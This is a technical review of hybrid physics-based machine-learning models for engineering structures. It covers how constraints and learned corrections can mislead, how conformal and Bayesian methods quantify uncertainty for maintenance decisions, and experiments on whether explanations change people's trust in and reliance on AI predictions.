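Li, Sharma and colleagues kept most of an established model of concrete and replaced only its formula for strength, which engineers otherwise have to calibrate with more than 38 parameters. A Gaussian process learned the strength from four laboratory tests, in which fluid or a similar surrounding pressure of 7 to 34 megapascals squeezed the concrete from the sides. The researchers added two constraints: strength must not fall as the pressure rises, and once the concrete has passed its peak strength, further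 shearing must not strengthen it again. These are the normalised errors at pressures not used in training:

| Pressure | Four tests, no constraints | Four tests with constraints | Four tests and four simulations, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 MPa | 8.3% | 11.2% | 3.4% |
| 25 MPa | 10.1% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| 39 MPa | 52.0% | 12.0% | 15.3% |
| Average of 23 pressures | 11.6% | 6.7% | 3.9% |

Without constraints, the model trained on four tests predicted that concrete becomes weaker at pressures above 34 MPa. The constraints removed this error but made predictions at 6 MPa worse. Doubling the data with four simulations reduced the average error more than the constraints did. However, this comparison favours the extra data, because the simulations came from the same established concrete model that supplied the correct answers at the untested pressures.

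### When the physical constraint is wrong

A constraint reduces the amount of data a model needs by excluding possible answers. Cicirello warns that a wrong constraint can keep training from exploring regions of valid answers and produce a poor or wrong model.

Suppose an engineer constrains a model so that the natural frequency it predicts for a structure never rises with temperature. This constraint is reasonable for many bridges but wrong for some tall concrete buildings. If such a building has a frequency of 1.00 Hz at 0°C, 1.01 Hz at 10°C and 1.02 Hz at 20°C, the best curve that never rises is a flat line at 1.01 Hz. More readings at these temperatures would give the same line. The engineer could see the mistake by plotting the errors against temperature, since they change steadily from negative to positive, and could confirm it by retraining the model without the constraint.

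The concrete model's assumption that concrete cannot regain strength is also false in some conditions. Li, Sharma and colleagues note that under very high pressure or extreme impact, concrete can harden again as its pores collapse, so they limited the model to moderate pressures. Someone using it to predict the effect of an explosion would need to know about that limit and could not learn it from the predictions.

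### When the learned part hides the physics

If the learned part is flexible enough, it can compensate for almost any mistake in the physical part. Cicirello lists this among the errors that engineers cannot yet detect and correct automatically. Suppose a hybrid model calculates a bridge's natural frequency from a fixed stiffness and adds a learned correction, which the operator retrains every month. If a crack lowers the frequency by 0.04 Hz, the next retraining lowers the correction by the same amount. The predictions then match the measurements again, but the model still uses the stiffness of an undamaged bridge.

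Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, argue that a hybrid model should not match the data by compensating for faulty physics. Their two criteria are that the learned part should be unable to imitate the physical part, and that adding it should not change the best-fit physical parameters. Mathematically, the product of the two parts' outputs must average zero over time, and so must the product of the learned output and the change in the physical output when a physical parameter changes slightly.

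Kuang and Lin demonstrated this with a simulated pendulum. The true restoring force is proportional to sin x, where x is the angle, but the physical model approximates it as proportional to x, which is nearly the same for small swings. When a periodic force at one frequency drives the pendulum, the physical model responds only at that frequency. They built the learned part to respond only at higher odd multiples of that frequency (three, five, seven and so on). The product of two waves of different frequencies averages to zero, so this design meets both criteria.

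With a moderate driving force, adding the learned part to the physical model reduced the error on new data from 12.45% to 6.25% of the size of the pendulum's movement. With a larger force, the pendulum swung over the top and the physical model failed, with an error of 88.76%. The learned part reduced this only to 81.83%. Kuang and Lin consider the hybrid's large error a success, because an unrestricted learned part could have fitted the data almost perfectly and hidden the fact that the physics was wrong.

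They are right where the physical part is needed to explain something, such as whether a member has lost stiffness. An owner who only needs a forecast in familiar conditions might reasonably prefer the better fit. The guarantee also covers only steady waves of one chosen size, unlike the loads that traffic puts on a bridge. Nor does keeping the physical model's parameters make them correct. For the simple machine, fitting the law alone gave the wrong efficiency, and a hybrid that met the second criterion would keep that value.

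A correction can also be right where the engineer has data and wrong elsewhere. For the simple machine, the Gaussian process learned the right correction of −0.43 at an effort of 4, but its correction fell to zero by an effort of 20, where the law implies −6.50. A correction proportional to effort would fit the same reading and reach −2.17 at 20, which is also far too small. The engineer can prevent this mistake only with readings at high effort or a better theory of friction.

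### Trustworthiness in geomechanics

Geologists who plan a nuclear waste repository need to know the stresses in the rock but have few measurements. A finite-element model can calculate the stresses, but a thorough study of its uncertain inputs requires millions of runs. In *About the trustworthiness of physics-based machine learning*, Degen, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) replace the finite-element model with a fast approximation, which they argue is more trustworthy than an ordinary neural network.

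They first ran 100 to 200 finite-element simulations with different rock properties, layer depths and boundary movements. From the results they extracted a small set of typical stress patterns. For any new inputs μ, the approximation is a weighted sum of these patterns:

stress(μ) = weight₁(μ) × pattern₁ + weight₂(μ) × pattern₂ + …

The patterns stay fixed, and Gaussian-process regression learns only how the weights depend on the inputs. One finite-element simulation took about 3 minutes, while one run of the approximation took 0.1 milliseconds. The researchers needed about 50 million runs, which would have taken about 285 years with the finite-element model, run one after another. Building the approximation took about 11 hours.

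For comparison, Degen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the stresses directly. On new inputs, its mean squared error was roughly ten times that of the weighted sum. Its stress curves also contained small oscillations with no physical explanation, whereas the weighted sum's errors were smooth shifts. The researchers conclude that their method is trustworthy because the part that can't be verified mathematically is limited to a few weights, and because physics and the shape of the rock layers can explain its errors.

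The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the approximation matches the finite-element model, not that it matches the rock. The study used no real stress measurements, so any wrong assumption in the simulations would carry over to the approximation. Extracting typical patterns also does not by itself make a model interpretable. Yan used essentially the same technique on the Vänersborg vibrations and obtained 1,348 patterns without physical meaning. Degen and colleagues needed 2 to 15 patterns in most cases and knew the inputs to every simulation.

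Their results also show that a low average error can mislead. When they varied the depth of the rock layers, the stresses at the boundaries between layers were visibly wrong, but the overall error stayed small because the boundaries are a small part of the model. Giving every layer the same number of elements solved the problem and reduced the number of patterns from 79 to 3.

The tests used flat layers and a simple linear law for the rock, and the physics did not reduce the amount of training data needed. According to a European Geosciences Union blog post, the method also requires more work from users, handles many parameters poorly and gives misleading answers if people apply it blindly.

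### Does adding physics restore interpretability?

The experiments show that physics can improve predictions when data are scarce, but none tested interpretability in Cicirello's sense. Bradley and colleagues measured errors and computing time, and no experiment compared how quickly engineers could diagnose a failed hybrid model and a failed black box.

There is still a good argument that some hybrids are easier to diagnose. On the Tamar Bridge, an engineer can plot the straight line against the measurements without the learned part and see where it misses the curve. A black box has no equivalent part to check. The constraints on the concrete model are less useful for diagnosis. They guarantee with high probability that predicted strength rises with pressure, but an engineer can't tell from them why the prediction at 30 MPa is off by 7%. Such constraints mainly improve accuracy outside the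 data, though they are at least written assumptions that someone can test.

A hybrid can also be harder to diagnose than the physical model inside it, because it has more possible causes of failure. The engineer has to consider wrong physical assumptions, bad data and poor training, and whether the physical model or the learned correction is masking an error in the other. To keep the physical model useful for diagnosis, the supplier should report its prediction and the learned correction separately every time. In the cracked bridge example, the combined prediction would look normal after retraining, but the owner would see that the correction had changed by 0.04 Hz in a month and could send an inspector to find out why.

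## Using quantified uncertainty to decide on inspection and repair

An owner cannot send an inspector every time a model's output changes, so the decision to inspect or repair depends on how likely a failure is before the next chance to act. A single predicted failure date is not enough to estimate that probability. If a model predicts that a component will last another 36 months, the chance that it fails within 24 could be one in 740 or one in 15, depending on how far off such predictions usually are. Most models of remaining useful life still give only a single figure, as Goglio, Zarouchas and Arias Chao (2025) note in *Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Prognostics Using Multimodal Knowledge for RUL Prediction*, a research plan for predicting failures in airliners.

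### How models produce an uncertainty

Learned models sometimes make wrong predictions with high confidence, as Yan, Mei and colleagues (2024) warn in *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics*. Bayesian inference, ensembles and conformal prediction are common ways to quantify a prediction's uncertainty.

Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution for the unknown quantity θ, the prior, and updates it with measurements:

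p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the prior and p(data | θ) is the probability of the measurements if θ were the true value. Suppose the records of similar bearings give an estimate of 500 hours of remaining life for a bearing, with a standard deviation of 200, and a vibration reading gives an estimate of 400 hours, with a standard deviation of 150. If both errors are normal and independent, the combined standard deviation s follows from 1/s² = 1/200² + 1/150², which gives 120 hours. The combined estimate is 436 hours, closer to the vibration estimate because that estimate is more precise.

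The 120-hour figure is right only if both standard deviations are right and the errors are independent. If an engineer had used the same bearing records to interpret the vibration reading, the two estimates could share an error, and the true uncertainty would then be larger.

Gaussian-process regression is also Bayesian, and its kernel is part of the prior. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Outside the range of the training data, a different kernel raised the share of true values inside the 95% intervals from 8% to 48% on one dataset and lowered it from 100% to 80% on another. Nobody could have told from the training data which kernel would work better beyond that range.

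An ensemble is a set of models trained separately, such as five neural networks with different random starting values. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. The total variance is the average of the five variances, which represents natural variability, plus the variance of the five means, which represents lack of knowledge. Suppose the networks predict means of 30, 34, 36, 38 and 42 months, each with a standard deviation of 7 months. The variance of the means is 16, so the total variance is 49 + 16 = 65, and the standard deviation is about 8 months. An engineer who considered only the disagreement between the networks would report a standard deviation of 4 months.

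This mistake occurs in practice. Boruah (2026), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, built 90% intervals from the disagreement between 100 models, but they contained only 65% of the measured strengths. Even the full calculation assumes that the networks' predictions differ where they are unreliable, but networks trained on the same flawed data may all make the same error.

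Conformal prediction sets the width of the interval from the model's errors on n calibration records, which the engineer keeps out of training. The program sorts these errors by size, smallest first. For a 90% interval, it takes the error ranked 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and extends the interval by that amount on either side of each new prediction. With 19 calibration records, this is the 18th error. If that error is 13 months, a prediction of 36 months gets an interval from 23 to 49 months.

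The method works because, if the new component is like the calibration ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It therefore has 18 chances in 20 of being no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error. The errors need not follow a normal distribution, and the model need not be good, since a bad model gets wide intervals. But the calibration records and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that only chance distinguishes them. A component that runs under a new load does not meet this condition.

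### Checking the intervals

A model's uncertainty is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To check this, an engineer applies the model to new records and calculates the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. This share, called the coverage, should be about 90% for 90% intervals.

Coverage is not enough by itself, because an interval from zero to a hundred years would always contain the truth. Lawal and colleagues therefore also use the Winkler score:

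score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value misses the interval

The score of a 90% interval is its width in months plus 20 points (2/α, with α = 0.1) for each month by which the failure falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If a component fails after 36 months, an interval from 29 to 43 scores 14 and one from 23 to 49 scores 26. If it fails after 26 months, the narrow interval scores 14 + 20 × 3 = 74 and the wide one still scores 26. Over many components, the average score is lowest when the intervals are as narrow as the prediction errors allow.

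The calibration records must come from machines that the model has not trained on. Lawal and colleagues tested this on simulated jet engines. When they took calibration readings from engines that had also supplied training data, the simplest conformal method's 95% intervals covered 90% of the readings from new engines. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, the intervals covered 96%. In the worst range of remaining life, coverage was 78% with shared engines and 90% with separate ones. The same kind of leakage inflated the bearing detectors' scores, and here it makes the intervals too narrow.

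### Coverage in studies of remaining life

In *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) trained a Gaussian process on records from two compressors that supply air to airliner cabins, and tested it on three others. Its 95% intervals contained the true remaining useful life in 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of the test windows. The average errors were 1,237, 128 and 761 flight hours, so good coverage doesn't mean a prediction is precise.

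The data are unusually realistic, but three compressors is a small sample, and successive windows from one compressor are not independent tests. The model predicts the fraction of life remaining, which the researchers converted into flight hours using each compressor's true total life. An operator learns that total only at the end of the compressor's life. The researchers' estimate of total life from early readings was 21% too high for one compressor, so an operator planning in flight hours would face more uncertainty than the coverage figures indicate.

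Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, reports that 95% intervals for simulated jet engines contained the true remaining life 93.5 to 95.2% of the time. The neural network predicts a mean and a variance, and the variance represents only noise in the data. The reported coverage is hard to reconcile with the paper's cap on the variance, which limits the standard deviation to about 4.5 cycles and the 95% interval to about 9 cycles either side of the prediction. The typical error is 16 to 20 cycles, so far fewer than 95% of the true values should have fallen inside the intervals, unless the network worked with rescaled lifetimes.

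Lawal and colleagues gave their models a harder test by training them on engines with compressor faults and applying them to a set that also included fan faults. Coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 53% to 99%, depending on the method. The simplest conformal method reached 94%, but its intervals were about 80 cycles wide on a scale that ends at 125. A prediction that an engine has between 20 and 100 cycles left would be little help in planning a workshop visit.

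### Good averages and bad groups

A coverage figure is an average, and the owner usually has to decide about one component. Liu (2026), in *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises*, predicted the capacity of battery cells one charging cycle ahead. Boruah predicted the fatigue strength of steel, and *SteelAgent* (2026) its tensile strength. All three aimed for 90% coverage:

| | All test records | Hardest case |
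|---|---|---|
| Battery capacity (Liu) | 90.6% | 64.2% for the worst cell in a typical test |
| Fatigue strength (Boruah) | 91.8% | 75.8% for the strongest quarter of the steels |
| Tensile strength (*SteelAgent*) | 91.0% | 37.6% for a data source left out of training |

Boruah's conformal intervals covered the strongest steels too rarely because they had the same width for every steel, about 98 megapascals, while the errors for the strongest steels varied 2.7 times as much as for the others. When Boruah calibrated each quarter separately, coverage of the strongest steels rose to 93.5% and their intervals widened to about 200 megapascals. This remedy requires enough calibration records in every group.

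When Liu gave more weight to calibration records from similar batteries, coverage of the worst cell rose only from 64.2% to 69.4%. Liu concludes that the variety of batteries in the calibration data limits what this weighting can achieve, and that more cycles from the same batteries would not help. The experiments on bearings led to a similar conclusion about training data.

Coverage of the tensile-strength intervals fell from 91.0% to 37.6% across the tests, but their average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals, so the drop could not be detected from the width. A change of season can also reduce coverage, though less severely. Lawal and colleagues fitted models to an air-pollution sensor's readings from before December. The models' 95% intervals covered 93 to 97% of the true values in other hours from that period, but the Gaussian process's intervals covered only 69 to 74% in each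 month from December to March.

One conformal method may give no finite interval when too few calibration records resemble the new one. In the hardest tests by Lawal and colleagues, this happened for 85% of the records on average. For the engines with the new fault, it happened for 37% of the records, and the intervals for 97% of the rest contained the true value. An owner could treat the lack of a finite interval as a reason to inspect, though this would not catch every unreliable prediction. For old concrete, the method gave finite intervals for only 3% of the records, and a third of those intervals were wrong.

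### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

Once the owner has a probability of failure, the usual rule is to calculate the expected cost of each action and choose the action with the lowest. The expected cost is the sum of the possible costs, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a model predicts that a component has 36 months left on average, and the owner can stop the machine for work only now or in 24 months. A failure costs €10 million and a repair €200,000. An inspection costs €20,000 and shows for certain whether the component would fail before month 24, in which case the owner repairs it. If p is the probability of failure before month 24, the expected costs in euros are:

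- waiting: 10,000,000 × p
- inspecting: 20,000 + 200,000 × p
- repairing now: 200,000

If the remaining life follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 months, month 24 is three standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 8 months, it is only one and a half below:

| | Standard deviation 4 months | Standard deviation 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure before month 24 | 0.135% | 6.7% |
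| Wait | **€13,500** | €668,000 |
| Inspect, and repair if necessary | €20,300 | **€33,400** |
| Repair now | €200,000 | €200,000 |

The predicted life is the same in both columns, but the owner should wait in one case and inspect in the other. Waiting is cheapest only while p is below about 0.2%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.2 months. An owner whose model gives a standard deviation of 4 months is close to the point where inspecting becomes cheaper. Repairing without an inspection would make sense only if p exceeded 90%.

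The rule suits an owner who makes many such decisions and can absorb an occasional loss. A small company has reason to be more cautious if a €10 million loss would bankrupt it. Where lives are at stake, the authorities may set a maximum probability of failure regardless of cost.

### The cost of false confidence

If the model's standard deviation is 4 months but the true figure is 8, as in the ensemble whose engineer counted only the disagreement between networks, the owner waits, expecting this to cost €13,500. The true expected cost of waiting is €668,000, about €635,000 more than that of inspecting. If instead the model's figure is 8 months and the true one is 4, the owner inspects unnecessarily and loses only about €6,800 on average.

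A calibration check could reveal that the model is overconfident. If the true standard deviation is twice the reported one, the model's 90% intervals will contain the actual life only about 59% of the time. Among 20 past components, the engineer would expect about 12 inside their intervals instead of 18. With only 5 past components, a similar shortfall could easily be due to chance.

Passing this check does not confirm the 0.135% probability, which comes from the far tail of the normal distribution. An engineer would need to observe about 740 components to expect one such failure. *SteelAgent* makes the related point that conformal intervals do not by themselves give the probability that a piece of steel meets a minimum strength. To calculate that probability, *SteelAgent* divides half the width of the 90% interval by 1.645 and treats the result as the standard deviation of a normal distribution.

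For an interval from 29.4 to 42.6 months, this gives a standard deviation of 4 months and a failure probability of 0.135%. But the conformal method guarantees only that up to 10% of components fall outside the interval. The expected cost of waiting could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of these components failed before month 24, to €1 million, if all of them did. A conformal lower limit that at most 0.2% of components fall below would need at least 499 calibration records, far more than most owners have. The owner must either assume a distribution or, when inspection costs this little, inspect.

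Some operators may prefer a simpler rule. Zhang and colleagues propose removing a compressor when the lower end of its prediction interval crosses a safety threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 24 months and a standard deviation of 5 months, the 95% interval starts at about 26 months, so the owner would wait, at an expected cost of €82,000, compared with about €21,600 for inspecting. With a standard deviation of 8 months, the interval starts at about 20 months, and the owner would pay €200,000 for a replacement that an inspection would probably have shown to be unnecessary. The interval's level therefore has to reflect the costs, and the rule omits the option of inspecting first.

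### What information is worth

The value of information is the lowest expected cost without the information minus the expected cost when the owner has it before acting. With a standard deviation of 8 months and no inspection available, the owner's best choice is to repair for €200,000. If a perfect inspection were free, the expected cost would be €13,400, because the owner would repair only the 6.7% of components that need it. The inspection is therefore worth up to about €186,600. With a standard deviation of 4 months, it is worth only about €13,200, which is less than its price.

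Information has no value if the owner would do the same whatever it showed, and it loses value if it is unreliable. For example, with a standard deviation of 8 months, an inspection that raises no false alarms is the best choice only if it finds more than about 75% of the components that would fail. Below that, repairing straight away is cheaper.

Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2022), in *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring*, applied this reasoning to the 50-year life of a simulated two-span bridge. Water gradually washes away the soil under the middle pier, and sudden events such as floods add damage. Twelve accelerometers record the bridge's vibration. A failure costs €50 million, a repair €600,000 and an inspection €20,000.

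The researchers simulated 1,000 possible histories of the bridge. In each one, a Bayesian calculation updates the estimate of the damage from the simulated readings and works out the yearly failure rate. The owner inspects if this rate would exceed 5 in 10,000 and repairs if it would exceed 1 in 1,000. Without monitoring, the owner also inspects every five years. The difference in average total cost is the value of monitoring:

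| Situation | Value of monitoring over 50 years |
|---|---|
| The owner notices every sudden event and inspects at once | €111,000 |
| Nobody notices the sudden events | €142,000 |
| Inspectors need a week to reach the bridge after an event, and an owner without monitoring closes it until then | €1,340,000 |
| The owner notices every event, and the authorities require repair at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 | €77,000 |

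These amounts exclude the price of the monitoring system. At the study's 2% discount rate, €111,000 corresponds to about €3,500 a year for 50 years, which would not pay for much equipment and analysis. The case for monitoring this bridge is therefore strong only when the monitoring prevents closures.

The large value of monitoring in that case depends on an assumed closure cost of €150,000 a day. Sudden events occur about once in 25 years, so an owner who closes the bridge for a week each time loses about €1.3 million over its life in today's money, almost all of that value. At the €12,000 a day calculated earlier for the Vänersborg Bridge, the same closures would cost about €0.1 million.

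Kamariotis and colleagues call their results an upper limit because they left out modelling errors and failures of the monitoring system. They also used the same computer model to generate the readings and interpret them, which is impossible for a real bridge. Some other simplifications lower the results. For example, the researchers chose the inspection and repair limits for an owner without monitoring, and other limits might suit a monitored bridge better.

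### Monitoring that ignores temperature

A single modelling error can make monitoring worse than no monitoring. In *Quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring considering environmental variability*, Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub followed one simulated history of the same bridge under three forms of management. With inspections only, the owner inspected 15 times and repaired the pier in year 33. With monitoring that allowed for the effect of temperature on the concrete's stiffness, the owner repaired it in the same year after only 5 inspections.

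With monitoring that ignored temperature, the calculation underestimated the damage throughout. This was probably because it assumed the concrete was as stiff as at 20°C, so the extra stiffness in colder weather masked part of the damage. The owner inspected 7 times and repaired the pier in year 38, five years late. The total cost, including the risk of failure, was higher than with no monitoring.

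This one history shows why false confidence is dangerous in a monitoring system, although it does not show how often the mistake would be so expensive. The owner had given up the five-yearly inspections, which could have corrected the estimate, because the system seemed to make them unnecessary.

Monitoring is also worth less when inspections are more accurate. In the same paper, its value was about €102,000 for a visual inspection error of 5%, €111,000 for 15% and €133,000 for 30%.

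### Presenting the result

An engineer could report the example with a standard deviation of 8 months in three ways:

| Format | Report |
|---|---|
| Interval | "90% interval for remaining life: 23 to 49 months" |
| Probability before a date | "About 1 chance in 15 of failure before month 24" |
| Recommended action | "Inspect now" |

The interval is useful for ordering parts and planning work, but a reader can easily miss the risk it implies. With a standard deviation of 4 months, the interval would be 29 to 43 months. The two intervals look fairly similar, but one implies a probability of early failure about 50 times as high as the other. The owner needs the probability of failure before a given date to calculate the costs, but that probability depends more heavily on the assumed distribution than the interval does.

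A recommended action is the easiest output to follow, but it doesn't show the costs used to choose it. If a failure cost less than about €500,000 instead of €10 million, waiting would be cheaper than inspecting. An owner who sees only "inspect now" cannot tell if the engineer used an outdated price. A yes-or-no output also doesn't show how close the decision was. Yan, Mei and colleagues give the example of a classifier that favours one class with a probability of 0.55. A user who saw only the winning class would not know that the sensible response might be to collect more data.

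Researchers have less evidence about what maintenance staff understand than about how to calculate intervals. The coverage studies tested predictions but did not test the people who use them. Broniatowski's advice to leave out the percentage, which he bases on psychological research, suits a crew that only has to carry out the work.

Summing up a 6.7% probability of failure as "it will probably be fine", as many people would, is accurate, but here it would lead the owner to wait, at an expected cost of €668,000. A report to an owner should therefore begin with the recommended action, then give the probability of failure before the next chance to act, the costs used in the calculation, and the interval, which is useful for planning. It should also state the coverage of past intervals for similar components and how many components that figure is based on.

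### Failures that no interval includes

An interval covers only the kinds of failure that the model or its calibration records include. Suppose the component in the example wears out as predicted, with a standard deviation of 4 months, but also has a 1% chance of failing before month 24 because of a leaking seal that nobody has considered. The total probability of failure is then about 1.1%, eight times the calculated figure. Waiting costs €113,000 on average instead of €13,500.

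Inspecting both the seal and the wear would have an expected cost of about €22,300. If the inspector checked only the wear, the owner would pay for the visit and still bear the risk from the seal, so the expected cost would be about €120,000, more than that of waiting. The list of possible failures therefore affects both the estimated probability of failure and the value of the inspection.

More data of the same kind may not reveal a mechanism that the model leaves out. If none of the calibration components had a leaking seal, the model can pass every coverage test without accounting for leaks. A physics-based calculation can have the same problem. At Sleipner, the engineers could have estimated the uncertainty in the concrete strength and the water pressure, but those estimates would not have included the mistake in the calculated shear forces.

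Owners can reduce this risk by asking people who know the machine how else it could fail, checking failure records for similar machines, and keeping some inspections that do not depend on the model. They can also add a margin for unknown causes, although its size is a matter of judgement.

### Why an interval does not give the cause of an error

Boruah writes that "interpretability and calibrated uncertainty are different questions". Under the decision rule, the owner in the example can choose between waiting, inspecting and repairing using only the probability of failure and the costs, without knowing how the model arrived at that probability.

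The difference matters when the intervals become unreliable. Suppose only 12 of the last 20 components failed within their 90% intervals. As *SteelAgent* notes, an engineer can keep a running estimate of coverage and investigate when it falls, but coverage alone does not identify what has changed. A drifting sensor, a new lubricant or a new type of fault could each cause the same drop.

For the strongest steels, Boruah found that the errors averaged almost exactly zero but varied widely, so the model did not consistently predict too high or too low. This wide variation explains why intervals of constant width failed, but not why the strength of these steels is harder to predict.

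The engineer could widen the intervals until they contained 18 of the 20 components, and the owner's decisions would probably improve for a while. But if a drifting sensor had caused the misses, the drift would continue and the wider intervals would eventually fail too. To check for drift, someone would have to compare the sensor with a second one.

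## Whether people trust white-box models more, and whether they should

Cicirello expects people to trust white-box models more, because the cause of a failure is easier to find in them. More trust could mean that engineers say they trust these models more, that they act on the predictions more often, or that they are right to do so. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an engineer might praise a readable model in a questionnaire and then ignore its predictions, or follow them when they are badly wrong.

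### How researchers measure trust

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate statements about a system, such as that it is reliable, and add up the ratings. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, calls the result perceived trust. He distinguishes it from demonstrated trust, which people show by relying on a system when they could do otherwise, for example by letting it carry out a task before they have seen its answer.

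People's stated reliance on an AI is a poor guide to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for language models, reports a correlation of only 0.26 between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they used its explanation to reach a decision. Stated reliance accounted for about 7% of the variation in behaviour. People who said they relied on the AI less were more likely to use the evidence. One of them said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

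To measure reliance on a numerical prediction, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Suppose an engineer first estimates that a gearbox has 20 months left, the model predicts 40, and the engineer settles on 30. The weight is 0.5, because the engineer moved 10 of the 20 months toward the model's prediction. A colleague who first estimated 39 months and kept to that would end up closer to the model, but with a weight of zero, because the model had no influence.

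Neither a questionnaire nor the weight of advice shows whether the trust is warranted, meaning that people's reliance matches how well the model performs in the conditions of use. Suppose researchers test two explanation methods on a good damage detector and a bad one, and people rate their trust from 1 to 5:

| | Trust in the good detector | Trust in the bad detector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
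| No explanation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Method A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Method B | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Method A raises average trust and method B leaves it unchanged, but only method B helps people tell the good detector from the bad one. A researcher who tested only the bad detector would count method A as a success because it made people trust that detector more.

Miller therefore recommends that researchers vary the quality of the system, for example by adding noise to one version, and check whether people rely more on the better one. He also wants participants to have something to lose, since trusting a system means accepting a risk.

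### What people say about explained models

People report somewhat more trust in systems that come with explanations. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between trust and explainability in its usual machine-learning sense. That correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Two thirds of the studies used surveys or questionnaires, so the result mostly concerns perceived trust.

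The effect was larger in an experiment with software engineers. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compared full explanations, which linked each comment to a specific code change, with limited explanations and with none. The reported statistics imply 34 participants. Trust scores were significantly higher with full explanations than with none, and the type of explanation accounted for about a fifth of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between people. But trust scores do not measure whether fuller explanations would help engineers reject more of the wrong comments.

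Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, measured trust and performance. They asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg-cooking machine until it produced a soft-boiled egg. An optimisation program recommended settings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Each participant cooked three eggs with only the recommendation, then three more with an added explanation that listed the settings to change and the ranges to try.

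With explanations, the average trust score rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The share of perfect eggs rose much more, from 29% to 54%. The form of the explanation, whether a chart, a list of rules or a few sentences, made no significant difference. The eggs without explanations always came first, so practice may account for part of both increases. The recommended settings were no more accurate than before, but the explanations added useful information, so some extra trust was probably warranted.

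### Readable models and apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model better when they can read it. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices using a model that was a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the prediction. With one exception, the researchers chose test apartments for which the two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded price, so differences in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

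The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. Those who could see how the two-input model worked were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did. Following the model would have improved their estimates, because its average error was smaller than theirs. They also rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, but this did not affect their estimates. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

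To see whether people would notice a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for such a small home. Participants who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those who did not. The later experiments examined why:

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Did people follow the readable two-input model more than the eight-input black box? | Did seeing the weights make people worse at correcting a large mistake? |
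|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | No | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not compared | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The difference probably arose because people who studied the weights paid less attention to the apartment. It disappeared when people were warned that the apartment was unusual or when they made an estimate first, although the third experiment differed from the others in more than one way.

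The results suggest some simple precautions. An engineer could write down an estimate of a bridge's condition before opening the model's report, and the software could flag readings outside the range of the training data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the model's details until the user asks for them.

The experiments also contain some evidence in favour of readable models. The researchers could read the model's weight for bathrooms, so they could easily design an apartment that would mislead it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. In Cicirello's terms, interpretability helped the people examining the model for weaknesses, but not those who received its predictions.

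*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also measured reliance. It tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to produce a different output. For a damage detector, such an explanation could give either a single vibration level that would not have triggered an alarm or a range of such levels. Only explanations with ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. When the researchers hid important inputs from the participants, this effect disappeared and all groups relied on the AI in most cases, perhaps because they had too little information to judge for themselves.

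### Heatmaps for visual inspection

Explanations clearly improved decisions in a factory. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. This produced 9,600 assessments. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that marked the suspected defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with or without heatmaps:

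| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

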